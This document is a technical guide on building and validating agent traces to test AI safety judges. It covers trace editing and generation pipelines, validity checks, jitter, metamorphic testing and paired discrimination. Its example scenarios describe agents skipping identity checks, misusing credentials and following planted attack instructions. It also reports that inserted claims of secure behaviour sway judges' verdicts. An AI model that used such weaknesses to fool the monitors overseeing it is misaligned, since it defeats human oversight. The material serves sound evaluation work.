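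The tool also edits single answers. In one test, a model rewrote ten answers from FORTRESS, a benchmark of misuse that threatens national security or public safety, to reverse each answer's correct label. Reviewers accepted the rewrites without changes, but the four judges matched the new labels only 50% of the time on average, with scores from 30% to 70%. The judges may have missed real changes, or some rewrites may not have reversed the correct label. A tester can't tell which from the scores, and so needs confidence in the labels before blaming the judges.

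Incidental changes can also affect verdicts. On answers from HarmBench, the judges averaged 68% when they read exact duplicates and between 50% and 62% when only the spacing had changed. These samples are small too, but a model that rewrites a message is likely to change much more than its spacing. A useful control is to have the editor reword the same messages without adding a fault and see whether the verdict changes.

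### Whole traces generated from a plan

Both kinds of editing require a suitable trace to start from. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a way to write traces from scratch. The researchers generated more than 100,000 to train a family of small safety judges, also named AgentDoG.

For each trace, the pipeline first draws one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 kinds of harm, which makes 1,120 possible combinations. It also chooses whether the agent will behave safely and selects candidate tools from a library of about 10,000. A planner model then writes a plan for the trace in which the risk arises naturally in a task, as in the closely related pipeline that produced ATBench. If the agent is supposed to behave safely, the plan also describes the agent's defence.

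After other models write the trace from the plan, a final component adds a summary of how the attack succeeded or how the agent stopped it. The summary may be useful for training, but it reveals the intended label, so anyone who uses the method for a test should remove it before the judge reads the trace.

The last stage filters the traces. Rules reject traces with missing turns or invalid tool calls, and rules and a language model together check that the events match the plan. Only about 52% of the traces pass. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a later version with more categories and a broader set of tools. This version can turn one outline into either a safe or an unsafe trace, and its filter keeps a trace only if the agent's observable behaviour supports the label.

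This filter improves the labels but can remove edge cases. The original pipeline keeps an unsafe trace only if it visibly shows that the agent went wrong, including either the harm itself or a clear path to it. The refund agent that skipped the check but paid the right person harmed nobody, so its trace might not pass. The filter will also tend to reject failures that are too subtle for its model to recognise, which are often the ones a tester wants. The surviving traces may be easier to judge than the situations they represent, especially for judges that resemble the filter.

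The intended verdict is more reliable than the finer labels. Li and colleagues used a closely related pipeline for ATBench, and their reviewers corrected only five safe/unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of risk, the failure mode or the harm. Those 165 corrections affected 129 of the unsafe traces, about a quarter of them. In a separate exercise, people agreed on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time. What the models wrote may not match the plan, so a tester who wants to count a judge's errors for each kind of situation should read each trace to confirm its kind.

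Even the safe/unsafe labels need checking before use. AgentDoG reports that four models gave verdicts on an earlier, 500-trace version of ATBench and disagreed on 227 of the traces. Some of those disagreements probably came from weak judges rather than unclear traces. "Checking constructed traces before using them" covers how to tell the two causes apart.

Some researchers also question whether generated traces are realistic. Chen and colleagues argue that when models write harmful behaviour freely, the result is artificial, and that editing successful runs preserves the way agents plan. This is plausible, because in a generated trace the model playing the agent is given a plan that includes the coming failure, and the tool results may contain little beyond what that plan requires. An actual run includes irrelevant search results, failed attempts and detours that nobody would think to invent.

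Li and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. People rated the traces' realism at 4.09 out of 5 on average. A small model's accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0% to 87.6% after training on 2,000 generated traces, which suggests that it learned something about unsafe behaviour beyond patterns specific to the generator. However, R-Judge is itself partly synthetic, and traces that seem realistic to people can still contain regularities in wording that a judge could pick up. Li and colleagues also caution against treating the traces as equivalent to those of deployed agents.

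### The refund case made three ways

The table shows what each method might produce for the refund agent. The mechanical version deletes only the identity check. For the generated version, the pipeline has drawn "inherent agent or LLM failures" as the source of risk, "procedural deviation or inaction" as the failure mode, financial harm as the consequence, and unsafe as the outcome.

| | Clean parent | Program deletes the check | Model edits the trace | Models write a new trace |
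|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | An $80 refund for a kettle | The same | The same | A $240 refund for headphones |
| **Identity check** | Succeeds | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Reasoning before the refund** | The check succeeded, so the refund can go ahead | The same | The order number is enough proof | The customer is upset, so speed matters |
| **Final reply** | Confirms the refund and thanks the customer for confirming their identity | The same | Confirms the refund | Apologises for the delay and confirms the refund |
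| **Who is paid** | The customer | The customer | The customer | An impostor |

The mechanical version differs least from its parent, but the agent now refers to a check that never happened. A tester could fix this by removing two phrases by hand, but that would add two more differences between the traces. The model's version is coherent, but the agent now gives a bad excuse for skipping the check. If a judge flags this version, the excuse may have contributed. The tester could tell the editor not to add any reasoning about the rule, then compare the texts to check that it complied.

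The tester wanted to know how judges treat a broken rule with a good outcome, but the impostor in the generated trace gives the filter a clear harm to find. Asking for a good outcome in the plan and relaxing the filter's requirement for harm might produce the right trace. The verdict on it would still not be comparable with the verdict on the kettle trace, because the amount, the product and the customer's manner differ. A safe version written from the same outline would be a closer match, although models could still word the two traces differently.

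### Choosing a method

A tester should edit an existing trace when they want to compare the judge's verdicts before and after a change, and generate a new one when no existing trace resembles the situation they want to test. The company with the shared drive, for example, has five traces in which an agent sent data outside without permission and none in which it had permission. Adding the user's permission to one of the five would fill the gap, and any change in the verdict would show how the judge responds to permission. If the company gave its agents access to a payment system for the first time, it would have no suitable trace to edit and would need to generate new ones.

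A program is the better choice for an edit when the change is small and the rest of the trace still makes sense. A model is worth the extra risk when the change affects several messages. The tester can also combine the methods by generating a safe trace, having a person check it, and using it as the parent for mechanical edits. The parent and its edited versions can then be compared closely, even in a situation that no agent has yet encountered.

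To construct a trace with no correct verdict, the tester can specify what the agent does and leave the intended label blank. AgentDoG's plans instead specify a safe or unsafe outcome from the start, and RAND's editor makes changes meant to either break or satisfy the rubric. Neither approach fits the agent that opened the credentials file, because the policy has no rule about opening files. The filter should check only that the trace is coherent and that the agent took the planned actions, because also requiring a clear verdict would remove the traces the tester wants.

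## Checking constructed traces before using them

Any of these methods can produce a trace that differs from the one the tester asked for. Suppose a model writes the refund trace, but an output limit cuts the text off just before the agent pays. In the text that remains, the agent looks up an order and does nothing wrong. A judge that calls this trace safe is right, but the tester has labeled it a violation and records a miss. If this happens in many traces, the judge will look unreliable, and the tester won't be able to tell from its score that the traces are at fault.

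### How a faulty test imitated a faulty judge

Something similar happened to Ballı, whose truncated Turkish answers were an earlier example of the test oracle problem. He took passages from Turkish Wikipedia and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write two short answers about each, one faithful to the passage and one contradicting it. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2) then had to pick the faithful answer. For English, he used ready-made pairs from HaluEval, a public benchmark.

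His code used the same function for writing answers and for judging them, with a single limit of five tokens. That is plenty for a judge that replies "A" or "B", but far too little for a written answer. GLM-5.2 was the judge that scored 32 points lower in Turkish than in English, and Ballı took the gap for a weakness in Turkish. (The paper is inconsistent about this score. Its methods section defines it as how often a judge makes the same choice when the options have different labels, while its results treat it as accuracy. The truncated answers could explain the gap on either reading.)

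He then made several checks, and each one increased his confidence. GLM-5.2 had scored 54% on the first 50 pairs, and with 500 pairs the estimate was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 68%. The other two judges did better, in an order that matched their general competence in Turkish. Published accounts suggested that GLM models had been trained on relatively little text in languages other than Chinese and English.

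Ballı also changed the producer, the model that writes the answers. GLM-5.2 scored 61% on 200 pairs by DeepSeek and 100% on pairs by Gemini. The gap had vanished, which strongly suggested that something was wrong with DeepSeek's answers, but Ballı concluded that GLM-5.2 had particular trouble judging DeepSeek's writing. He had noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but he explained this within his theory, reasoning that very short answers would lower the weakest judge's score most.

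Ballı found that the theory was wrong when he read about twenty of the raw answers. Most were the start of a polite reply, the Turkish for "Of course", cut off mid-sentence. Across the whole set, none of the supposedly false answers was usable: 81.0% were truncated openings like this, 12.2% were identical to the faithful answer, and 6.8% were other fragments. Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told the producer to leave out introductory phrases. After that, 98.8% of the answers were usable, and GLM-5.2 scored 100% on 80 pairs.

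The fault also distorted a real effect. Ballı had measured whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it. GLM-5.2 preferred the bullet at every answer length, though not equally strongly, and DeepSeek's preference reversed between short and long answers. By shortening the answers, the fault had changed the size of these preferences. A distorted effect is harder to notice than an invented one because it only changes size when somebody fixes the test, instead of disappearing.

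Adding more judges would not have exposed the problem either. A majority vote of the three judges scored 96.2% on the damaged Turkish pairs, which looks like a good result.

### What a program can check and what a person has to read

Ballı also tested whether faults in mechanical edits are easier to find. He wrote a program to change the number in each of 50 Turkish sentences and deliberately made it skip some at random. It skipped 20. Comparing each output with its original identified all 20 failures and all 30 genuine edits, without a model or a human reader.

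The comparison was certain to catch a skipped edit, because a skipped edit leaves two identical texts. It would not catch a program that changed the wrong number. The contrast with model-written items is also weaker than Ballı suggests, because the same comparison would have flagged the 12.2% of his false answers that matched the faithful ones, which should have been enough to prompt a closer look. Most model services also report when an output stopped at the length limit, so a tester can log this and reject the item.

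For faults that a program can't find, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before computing any results. A condition here is one combination of producer, language and prompt. If a share $p$ of the items are faulty, the chance that $n$ random items include no faulty one is $(1-p)^n$. To see at least one with probability $C$, the tester therefore needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

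To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reader needs to check 7 items if half are faulty, 13 if 30% are, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 items is therefore likely to reveal a fault that ruins a large part of a condition, but can easily miss a rare one. If 5% of the items are faulty, a reader who stops at 20 has only a 64% chance of seeing one, and would need to read 90 to reach 99%.

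The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every fault they see. A reader who recognises only half of them has to replace $p$ with $p/2$, which raises the number from 13 to 29 when 30% of the items are faulty.

Ballı also advises reporting the average length of the generated text and the share of items that are obviously defective. If that share reaches 10%, he would fix the condition or drop it before computing any statistics. He took these thresholds from his own case and doesn't claim they are universal. Length needs a suitable comparison, because the correct answers in HaluEval average 2.2 words, almost the same as his damaged ones.

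The study covered short answers, one pipeline and one accidental fault, and it included no agent traces. The sampling formula still applies to traces, as does the lesson that running a faulty test on more items only makes the wrong answer more precise. However, traces take much longer to read than short answers. Twenty traces of ATBench's average length come to about 79,000 tokens, which takes roughly four hours.

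Traces also have more places where generation can fail. One model call may write the user's request, another the tool results, and another the final reply, each with its own prompt and length limit. A tester can check for truncation by reading 20 outputs from each call, which is quicker than reading whole traces. To find contradictions between steps, somebody has to read the trace from start to finish.

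### Three questions about each test

A trace can be complete and well written and still be a bad test. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) distinguish three ways this can happen. SANE is a system in which a language-model agent reads a judge's instructions and designs tests for it. Each test starts from a recipe, which describes a change to a text and how the judge's score should respond. A model then applies the recipe to particular texts to make test cases. One recipe for a toxicity judge is to add belittling remarks without swear words to a neutral summary, which should not lower the toxicity score.

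The table applies their three questions to the shop's refund policy.

| Question | A refund test that fails |
|---|---|
| **Does the recipe suit what the judge should measure?** | The recipe adds spelling mistakes to the agent's reply and expects the judge to flag more traces, but the policy has no rule about spelling |
| **Does the case carry out the intended change?** | The recipe removes the identity check, but the editing model deletes only a sentence that mentions it |
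| **Does the expected relation hold for this case?** | The check is gone, but the customer had already passed another one earlier in the conversation |

Misreading a policy can invalidate every test built on that reading. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts rules from a company's policy and writes tasks that tempt an agent to break them. The model extracted a rule from one airline's policy that passengers may not exceed their free baggage allowance, but the policy lets them pay $50 for each extra bag. A test built on this rule would count correct behaviour as a violation, however carefully somebody wrote the trace. The researchers compared the 40 extracted airline rules with their own reading of the policy and found that 90% were right.

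Ludwick and Hsiao combine the three questions into one probability. Let $A$ mean that the recipe suits the judge, $Z$ that the case carries out the change, and $I$ that the expected relation holds. The share of cases that pass all three is

$$\Pr(A, Z, I) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z).$$

Each factor counts only the cases that passed the earlier questions. Suppose that 90% of recipes suit the judge, 80% of the cases made from those recipes carry out the change, and the expected relation holds in 90% of those. Then the valid fraction is only $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.648$, even though each stage succeeds at least 80% of the time. The tester would need about 155 candidates to get 100 valid cases. If nobody removed the invalid ones, a flawless judge could score as low as 64.8%, because its correct verdicts on them might all contradict what the tester expected.

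It saves work to ask about the recipe first, since rejecting one recipe avoids making any cases from it.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness, the RAND tool described in "Constructing the traces", which applies a fixed set of recipes to every judge. They used both to test judges that score summaries for faithfulness to the source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests for both tools, and nobody edited them by hand. They counted a recipe as validated if at least 6 of 10 sampled cases passed all three questions.

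| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipe suits the judge** | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| **Case carries out the change** | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| **Expected relation holds** | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| **Case passes all three** | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| **Recipes proposed, counted per judge** | 133 | 35 |
| **Recipes validated** | 77 | 21 |
| **Validated recipes that exposed a fault in a judge** | 31 | 10 |

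SANE had 3.7 times as many validated recipes as the older tool because it proposed more of them. A slightly smaller share of its cases were valid. Its lead shrinks under the stricter standard that all ten cases must pass, which leaves SANE with 22 validated recipes and the older tool with 14. Of these, 8 of SANE's and 7 of the older tool's exposed a fault.

The counts of exposed faults may be too high for both tools. A recipe counted as exposing a fault if a judge gave an unexpected score on just one valid case, and the researchers ran each judge only once per text. The tests allow for some noise in the scores, but if 3% of cases failed by chance, about 26% of recipes with ten cases would appear to expose a fault.

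Ludwick and Hsiao also checked whether better judges passed more of the tests. They had 11 models judge faithfulness and ranked them by the share of tests they passed. They then compared this ranking with one based on how well each model separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labeled collection. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the older tool.

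This is encouraging for SANE, but it covers only faithfulness. The comparison also used 165 cases from SANE but only 55 from the older tool. A pass rate of 90% on 55 cases has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which could easily reorder judges with similar scores. With only 11 judges, the older tool's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

Both sets of cases had passed the same three validation questions, so something other than measured validity must explain the difference between them. Most judges passed most of the older tool's cases, which left little basis for ranking the judges. After removing invalid traces, a tester still needs to check whether the remaining ones are hard enough to separate good judges from bad.

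The validator was a language model, GPT-5.2, which answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. Three answers from one model are likely to share the same mistakes, and no person checked a sample of them, which Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge as a limitation. The 56.8% is therefore the share of cases that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the share that are valid could be higher or lower. A tester who uses a model this way can estimate its error rate by answering the same questions by hand for two random samples, one of cases the model accepted and one of cases it rejected.

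### What people find when they check

Human reviewers often reject traces that passed automatic checks. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a collection of traces in which an agent goes wrong without any attack, for example by making a transfer without confirming the recipient. Models wrote most of the traces from 30 descriptions of settings such as banking and travel booking. Rules and a model then screened them for invalid tool calls, inconsistent states, broken dependencies between steps and unnatural language.

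Three people independently accepted or rejected each of 1,147 candidate traces. All three accepted 685, all three rejected 131, and they disagreed on the other 331. On average, two reviewers agreed on 80.76% of the traces. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54. Wang and colleagues kept only the traces that all three accepted, which removed about 40% of the candidates.

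Requiring unanimity suits a collection that needs dependable labels, but it can remove edge cases, as AgentDoG's filter can. A single accept-or-reject question also hides why reviewers reject a trace. One may reject it because a tool returned an impossible result, and another because they disagree about whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe. Asking separately whether the events make sense and what verdict they deserve lets the tester discard incoherent traces and keep coherent ones whose verdict reviewers dispute.

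After the synthetic traces had been unanimously accepted, three other people trained on the same guidelines judged them without seeing the labels. Their judgments matched the labels 93.1% of the time on average, so some of the accepted traces must be unclear, or at least easy to misread.

Abichandani and colleagues did a smaller audit of whether agents had completed their tasks correctly, not of safety verdicts. Each generated task comes with statements that a successful run should satisfy, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a run satisfies them. The tasks had already passed automatic checks that the database supported their facts and that the agent could give the expected response. The researchers examined 20 runs that GPT-4.1 had marked fully successful, ten from an airline benchmark and ten from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks on a personal device.

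They confirmed 6 of the 10 airline runs and 4 of the 10 ToolSandbox runs. Of the ten they could not confirm, four had statements so loose that a wrong run could satisfy them, three had tasks with missing details, and three were errors by the judge, GPT-4.1. The test material was therefore at fault in seven of the ten. Because the sample is small, 10 confirmed out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

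They also examined 27 failed runs and blamed the agent for 19 of them. The other eight came from invalid tasks, bad data or an error by the judge. A tester who investigated only the failures would have missed the ten doubtful successes.

The same bias can arise when testing a safety judge. If the tester rereads only the traces on which the judge disagreed with the intended label, every correction will raise the judge's score. The tester can avoid this by finishing the checks before running the judge. If they find a fault afterwards, they should look for it in every trace, including those on which the judge seemed right.

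### A checklist for constructed traces

These checks apply whether or not a trace has an intended label. A program can do part of each check, but a person should also read a sample of traces from every condition.

1. Check that the tool results fit the calls. Each result should answer the call before it, with the same names, dates and amounts, and later results should reflect earlier changes. Abichandani and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong in tasks from other generators. One task expected the agent to enter a postal address as an order number, and two unrelated tasks used the booking code "HATHAT", which matched no booking. A contradiction is acceptable if it is the agent's mistake and the tester intended it. In one HINTBench trace, the agent states a hotel's address after the lookup has failed, and this is the fault that the judge should find. If the tool itself had returned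 two different addresses for the same hotel, the trace would be broken.

2. Remove anything that hints at the intended label. One of EDGEGEN's task descriptions, which tell a model how to play the user, states that the agent must refuse any request to send messages, which is the rule under test. The same task includes a reminder with the word "SYNTHETIC" in its name. To look for less obvious hints, the tester can show a model only the parts of each trace that should not affect the verdict, such as file names and customer names, and ask it to guess the label. With 100 traces, half of them safe, more than 60 correct guesses would be hard to put down to luck.

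3. Look for signs of editing. These include gaps in step numbers or timestamps, a sudden change in writing style, and references to something the edit removed, like the refund agent's thanks for an identity check that never happened. After comparing the trace with its clean parent, the tester can find most of the leftovers by searching the rest of the text for the names of deleted tools and values. If the editing program also alters spacing or the order of fields, the tester should run the clean parent through the same program with the edit switched off. Otherwise the judge might respond to the formatting.

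4. Compare length and detail with actual runs. The traces in HINTBench average 24 steps and those in ATBench about nine, so neither collection would suit an agent that normally takes 60. The tester should also compare the safe and unsafe traces with each other, because a judge could use length as a clue if one group is much longer. Small details deserve a look too. The failed hotel lookup in HINTBench returns an error whose name refers to a rate limit and whose message blames a timeout. Actual software can be this confusing, but a tester who sees many such errors should suspect the generator.

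5. Remove near-duplicates, or at least account for them. A program can find them by measuring how many word sequences each pair of traces has in common. Traces that share a template tend to produce the same errors, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. If $n$ traces come in groups of $m$, and the judge's errors within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the traces are worth about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. HINTBench has 536 synthetic traces from 30 settings, or about 18 per setting, so a correlation of only 0.1 would make them worth about 200. A clean parent and its edited versions are near-duplicates by design. The tester should keep these together and treat each family as one unit when calculating a margin of error.

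## Testing a judge with pairs of traces

Metamorphic testing is a software testing method that checks expected relations between outputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* as a response to the test oracle problem.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, confirming that no shorter route exists is about as hard as the original problem. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong. In their worked case, running a faulty program with the endpoints swapped and on two parts of the route exposed the error.

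The method has limits that also apply to safety judges. When two answers don't match, the tester can't tell from the mismatch which one is wrong. Both answers can be wrong and still match, as they would if a program doubled every distance. The tester also has to understand the problem well enough to state the relation correctly. For example, in a network with one-way links, the two distances can differ without any error.

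### Expected relations between verdicts

Two kinds of expected relation are useful for testing safety judges. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that should not matter, and it should not become more favourable after an edit that makes the agent's behaviour worse.

Both apply to the credentials trace. Renaming the folder that holds the file should leave the judge's verdict unchanged, whatever it is. The version in which the agent also logs in should not get a more favourable verdict than the original.

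This last relation is weak when there are only two possible verdicts, because a judge that returned "safe" for both traces would satisfy it. Since the policy forbids using other people's credentials, the tester can also require "unsafe" for the version with the login, even though the correct verdict on the original remains open.

Judges that return scores allow a finer comparison. Ludwick and Hsiao's toxicity test uses a small tolerance $\epsilon$ to allow for noise, so the relation is $s_{\text{edited}} \geq s_{\text{original}} - \epsilon$. On Wang and Gao's five-point risk scale, a drop from 5 to 3 after the agent logs in would be a warning sign, even though both scores count as unsafe.

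A tester should first rerun the judge on identical traces to see how often its verdict changes. The tester should then make edits that should not affect the verdict and count any additional changes. It makes sense to worsen the behaviour and check whether the verdicts become more severe only after these two steps.

### Measuring jitter

Jitter is the rate at which a judge's verdict changes when the tester reruns the same input. Weng and colleagues measured it by running each input three times and calculating how often two runs disagreed. Three runs make three pairs, so the verdicts "safe", "safe" and "unsafe" disagree in two of the three pairs. If a judge flags a trace with probability $p$ on every run, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 18% when $p$ is 0.9 and 50% when $p$ is 0.5.

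Much of the jitter comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which is unrelated to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%. GPT-4.1-mini improved less, from 13.9% to 7.9%, and at temperature zero its verdicts still changed on 7 of 29 questions. The remaining changes probably come from rounding differences and the way the provider groups requests, which the tester can't control.

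Other studies give similar figures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the input at temperature zero or inserted a random string.

Jitter also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how well judges agreed with themselves over three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Qwen 3 scored close to 0.8 on a test of summaries, but on a chatbot benchmark DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.265. None of these studies used agent traces, so a tester has to measure jitter on the traces being tested.

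A judge with low jitter can still be inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that judges gave nearly the same scores on repeated runs but were consistently too harsh or too lenient, in ways that differed from judge to judge. Averaging more runs of such a judge reduces the jitter but does not correct the bias.

### Edits that should not matter

Once the tester knows the jitter, they can edit the traces in ways that should not affect the verdict and subtract the jitter from the share of verdicts that change. If 12% of verdicts change after reformatting and the jitter is 5%, the excess is 7 percentage points. Weng and colleagues use this calculation for rewordings of the policy (see "Testing a judge by changing the policy it applies"), but it works equally well for edits to the trace.

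The disagreement rate for edited pairs and the rate for repeated runs on the same trace have to come from the same kind of comparison. Suppose a judge gives its less common verdict on 10% of runs. Two single runs then disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. A tester who compared a single run on each edited trace with the majority verdict on the original, then subtracted the 18%, would underestimate the judge's sensitivity to the edits by about six percentage points.

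Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, changed the wording of traces without changing what the agent did. In the current version of the paper, they took runs by the model Gemma-4-31B-it on 800 tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions or malicious code. They edited each trace in four ways:

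- They added a sentence to the agent's final answer claiming that it had completed the task securely.
- They added a sentence claiming that the agent had failed or behaved insecurely.
- They had a language model condense the trace while keeping the main actions.
- They deleted the agent's written reasoning.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged whether each attack had succeeded, both as a plain judge and as an agent judge. The plain judge received the trace, the tools' code and the final state of the files in one prompt, while the agent judge could explore a restored copy of the environment. The table shows how many security verdicts changed and how many attacks each judge considered successful.

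| Edit | Plain judge: verdicts changed | Plain judge: attacks judged successful | Agent judge: verdicts changed | Agent judge: attacks judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 70.1% | – | 49.0% |
| **Claim of secure behaviour** | 10.1% | 70.9% | 15.9% | 50.8% |
| **Claim of insecure behaviour** | 10.5% | 67.9% | 16.8% | 43.6% |
| **Condensed trace** | 11.9% | 70.9% | 21.5% | 53.6% |
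| **Reasoning deleted** | 12.0% | 65.8% | 16.4% | 44.6% |
| **Any of the four** | 25.4% | – | 40.9% | – |

Fu and colleagues conclude that wording, summarisation style and added claims influence the judges. However, they report no reruns of the unedited traces, so some of these changes may be jitter. The figures in the bottom row are high partly because each trace has four chances to change. If the edits had no effect, and jitter produced changes at the average rate for a single edit (11.1% and 17.7%), about 26% and 40% of traces would change at least once, which is very close to the reported figures. That much jitter would be high for a judge at temperature zero, but an agent judge that explores an environment can take a different path on every run.

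With both judges, added claims of secure behaviour raised the number of attacks judged successful, and added claims of insecure behaviour lowered it, although some of the differences are tiny. Taking the claims at face value would have had the reverse effect.

One change is too one-sided to be random variation. On the 200 tasks where the attacker had hidden malicious code in a tool, condensing the trace raised the share of attacks that the agent judge considered successful from 10.0% to 33.5%. Fu and colleagues' checker, which compares recorded events with formal rules, found that 99% of these attacks had succeeded. If the checker is right, condensing the traces corrected many of the judge's errors. The changed verdicts show that the judge is unstable, but not which version of a trace it judged correctly.

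The formal checker's verdicts did not change, because it doesn't read the text that the researchers edited. That is an advantage wherever somebody can write the rules formally. But an evaluator can pass this kind of test by ignoring its input, so passing is not evidence that its verdicts are right.

### Edits that make the behaviour worse

A judge that always returned "unsafe" would have no jitter, and no harmless edit would change its verdict. It would look perfectly reliable until the tester made an edit that should change the verdict. Weng and colleagues similarly note that a judge that ignored its policy would pass any test that only reworded the policy.

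The table shows how three useless judges would do. Each of them passes at least one of the tests.

| Judge | Identical input run again | Edits that should not matter | Edits that worsen safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always returns "unsafe"** | Passes: no changes | Passes: no changes | Fails: the verdict never moves |
| **Tosses a coin** | Fails: half of all pairs disagree | Passes: no changes beyond jitter | Fails: as many verdicts improve as worsen |
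| **Flags any trace that looks edited** | Passes: no changes | Fails: harmless edits trigger it | Passes: harmful edits trigger it |

The last column catches the judge that always returns "unsafe" only if the tester counts how often the verdict changes. This judge would pass a test that only checks that the verdict never becomes more favourable. The clean parents therefore need to be traces that a sound judge would clear, and the edits need to break a rule clearly enough that a sound judge would flag the result.

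### A support desk with known faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a test of this kind around a simulated support desk. An agent has seven tools and a written procedure for handling refund requests. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm that the customer is eligible. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate the case if no refund is due, and send a reply that makes only claims the tool results support. The requests fall into six scenarios, including full-price refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, expired refund periods and orders already refunded.

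The agent in this test is a script that always follows the procedure correctly, so nobody had to label its runs. A program creates a faulty trace by changing one thing in the script's list of actions and running the list again, so the tool results come from the simulated desk and match the new actions. The refund tool is built to pay even if the agent never checked eligibility, as an ordinary payment system would. If it refused, the simulation would block some of the violations the test is meant to include.

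The collection has 400 traces. 100 are clean and 300 contain one fault each, split evenly among fault types, with 50 traces per type. Mohammadi asks judges whether a trace is faulty, which is broader than asking whether it is unsafe. For example, looking up an order twice breaks the procedure but probably harms nobody, while paying a refund without an eligibility check could cost the shop money.

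One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, with instructions not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a fault. Another received the whole trace, including every thought, action and tool result, with instructions to check each step. Both used Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that runs on a single workstation. Mohammadi also tested the smaller Llama-3.1-8B with the step-checking prompt, a majority vote over three runs of the 14B step-checking judge, and a program with eight fixed rules.

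### Paired discrimination

The reply-only judge, which couldn't see the steps, flagged 61% of the faulty traces and 33% of the clean ones. To find out how much of its recall reflects detection of the faults, Mohammadi compares each faulty trace with the clean trace it was made from.

Paired discrimination is the share of faulty traces a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents it flags. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the judge flags faulty trace $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_i^0$ be the same for its clean parent. Over $n$ pairs,

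$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - y_i^0\right) = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n},$$

where $b_{10}$ counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty trace, and $b_{01}$ counts those in which it flags only the parent. Pairs that get the same verdict twice contribute nothing. A perfect judge scores +1, and a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the fault scores about 0.

In the main test, 251 of the 300 faulty traces had a parent among the 100 clean runs. The reply-only judge flagged only the faulty trace in 43 of these 251 pairs and only the parent in 2, so $\Delta = (43-2)/251 = +0.163$. The table gives the same calculation for all five judges.

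| Judge | Faulty traces flagged | Clean traces flagged | Only the faulty trace flagged | Only the parent flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eight fixed rules** | 66.7% | 0% | 151 | 0 | +0.602 |
| **14B, reply only** | 61.3% | 33% | 43 | 2 | +0.163 |
| **14B, checks each step** | 85.7% | 0% | 208 | 0 | +0.829 |
| **8B, checks each step** | 99.0% | 100% | 0 | 3 | −0.012 |
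| **14B, majority of three** | 84.3% | 1% | 204 | 0 | +0.813 |

The 8B judge had the highest recall but could not tell faulty traces from clean ones. It flagged 397 of the 400 traces, and the three it cleared were all faulty. Its F1 was still 85% because three quarters of the traces are faulty. Its explanations might also have reassured a tester, since it identified the faulty step in 222 of its 297 correct flags.

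Pairing is needed because subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall can overstate how well a judge detects faults. For the reply-only judge, subtraction gives 61.3% − 33% = 28.3 points, compared with 16.3 from pairing. The judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the other 66. The program can insert some faults only where a refund is due, so the faulty traces include more of the situations this judge tends to flag even without a fault. Comparing each faulty trace with its own parent removes this effect.

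Recall still greatly overstates how many faults the reply-only judge detected when the faults are sorted by their consequences. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of those that left the outcome correct. Its discrimination against the clean parents was only +0.393 for the first group and +0.048 for the second.

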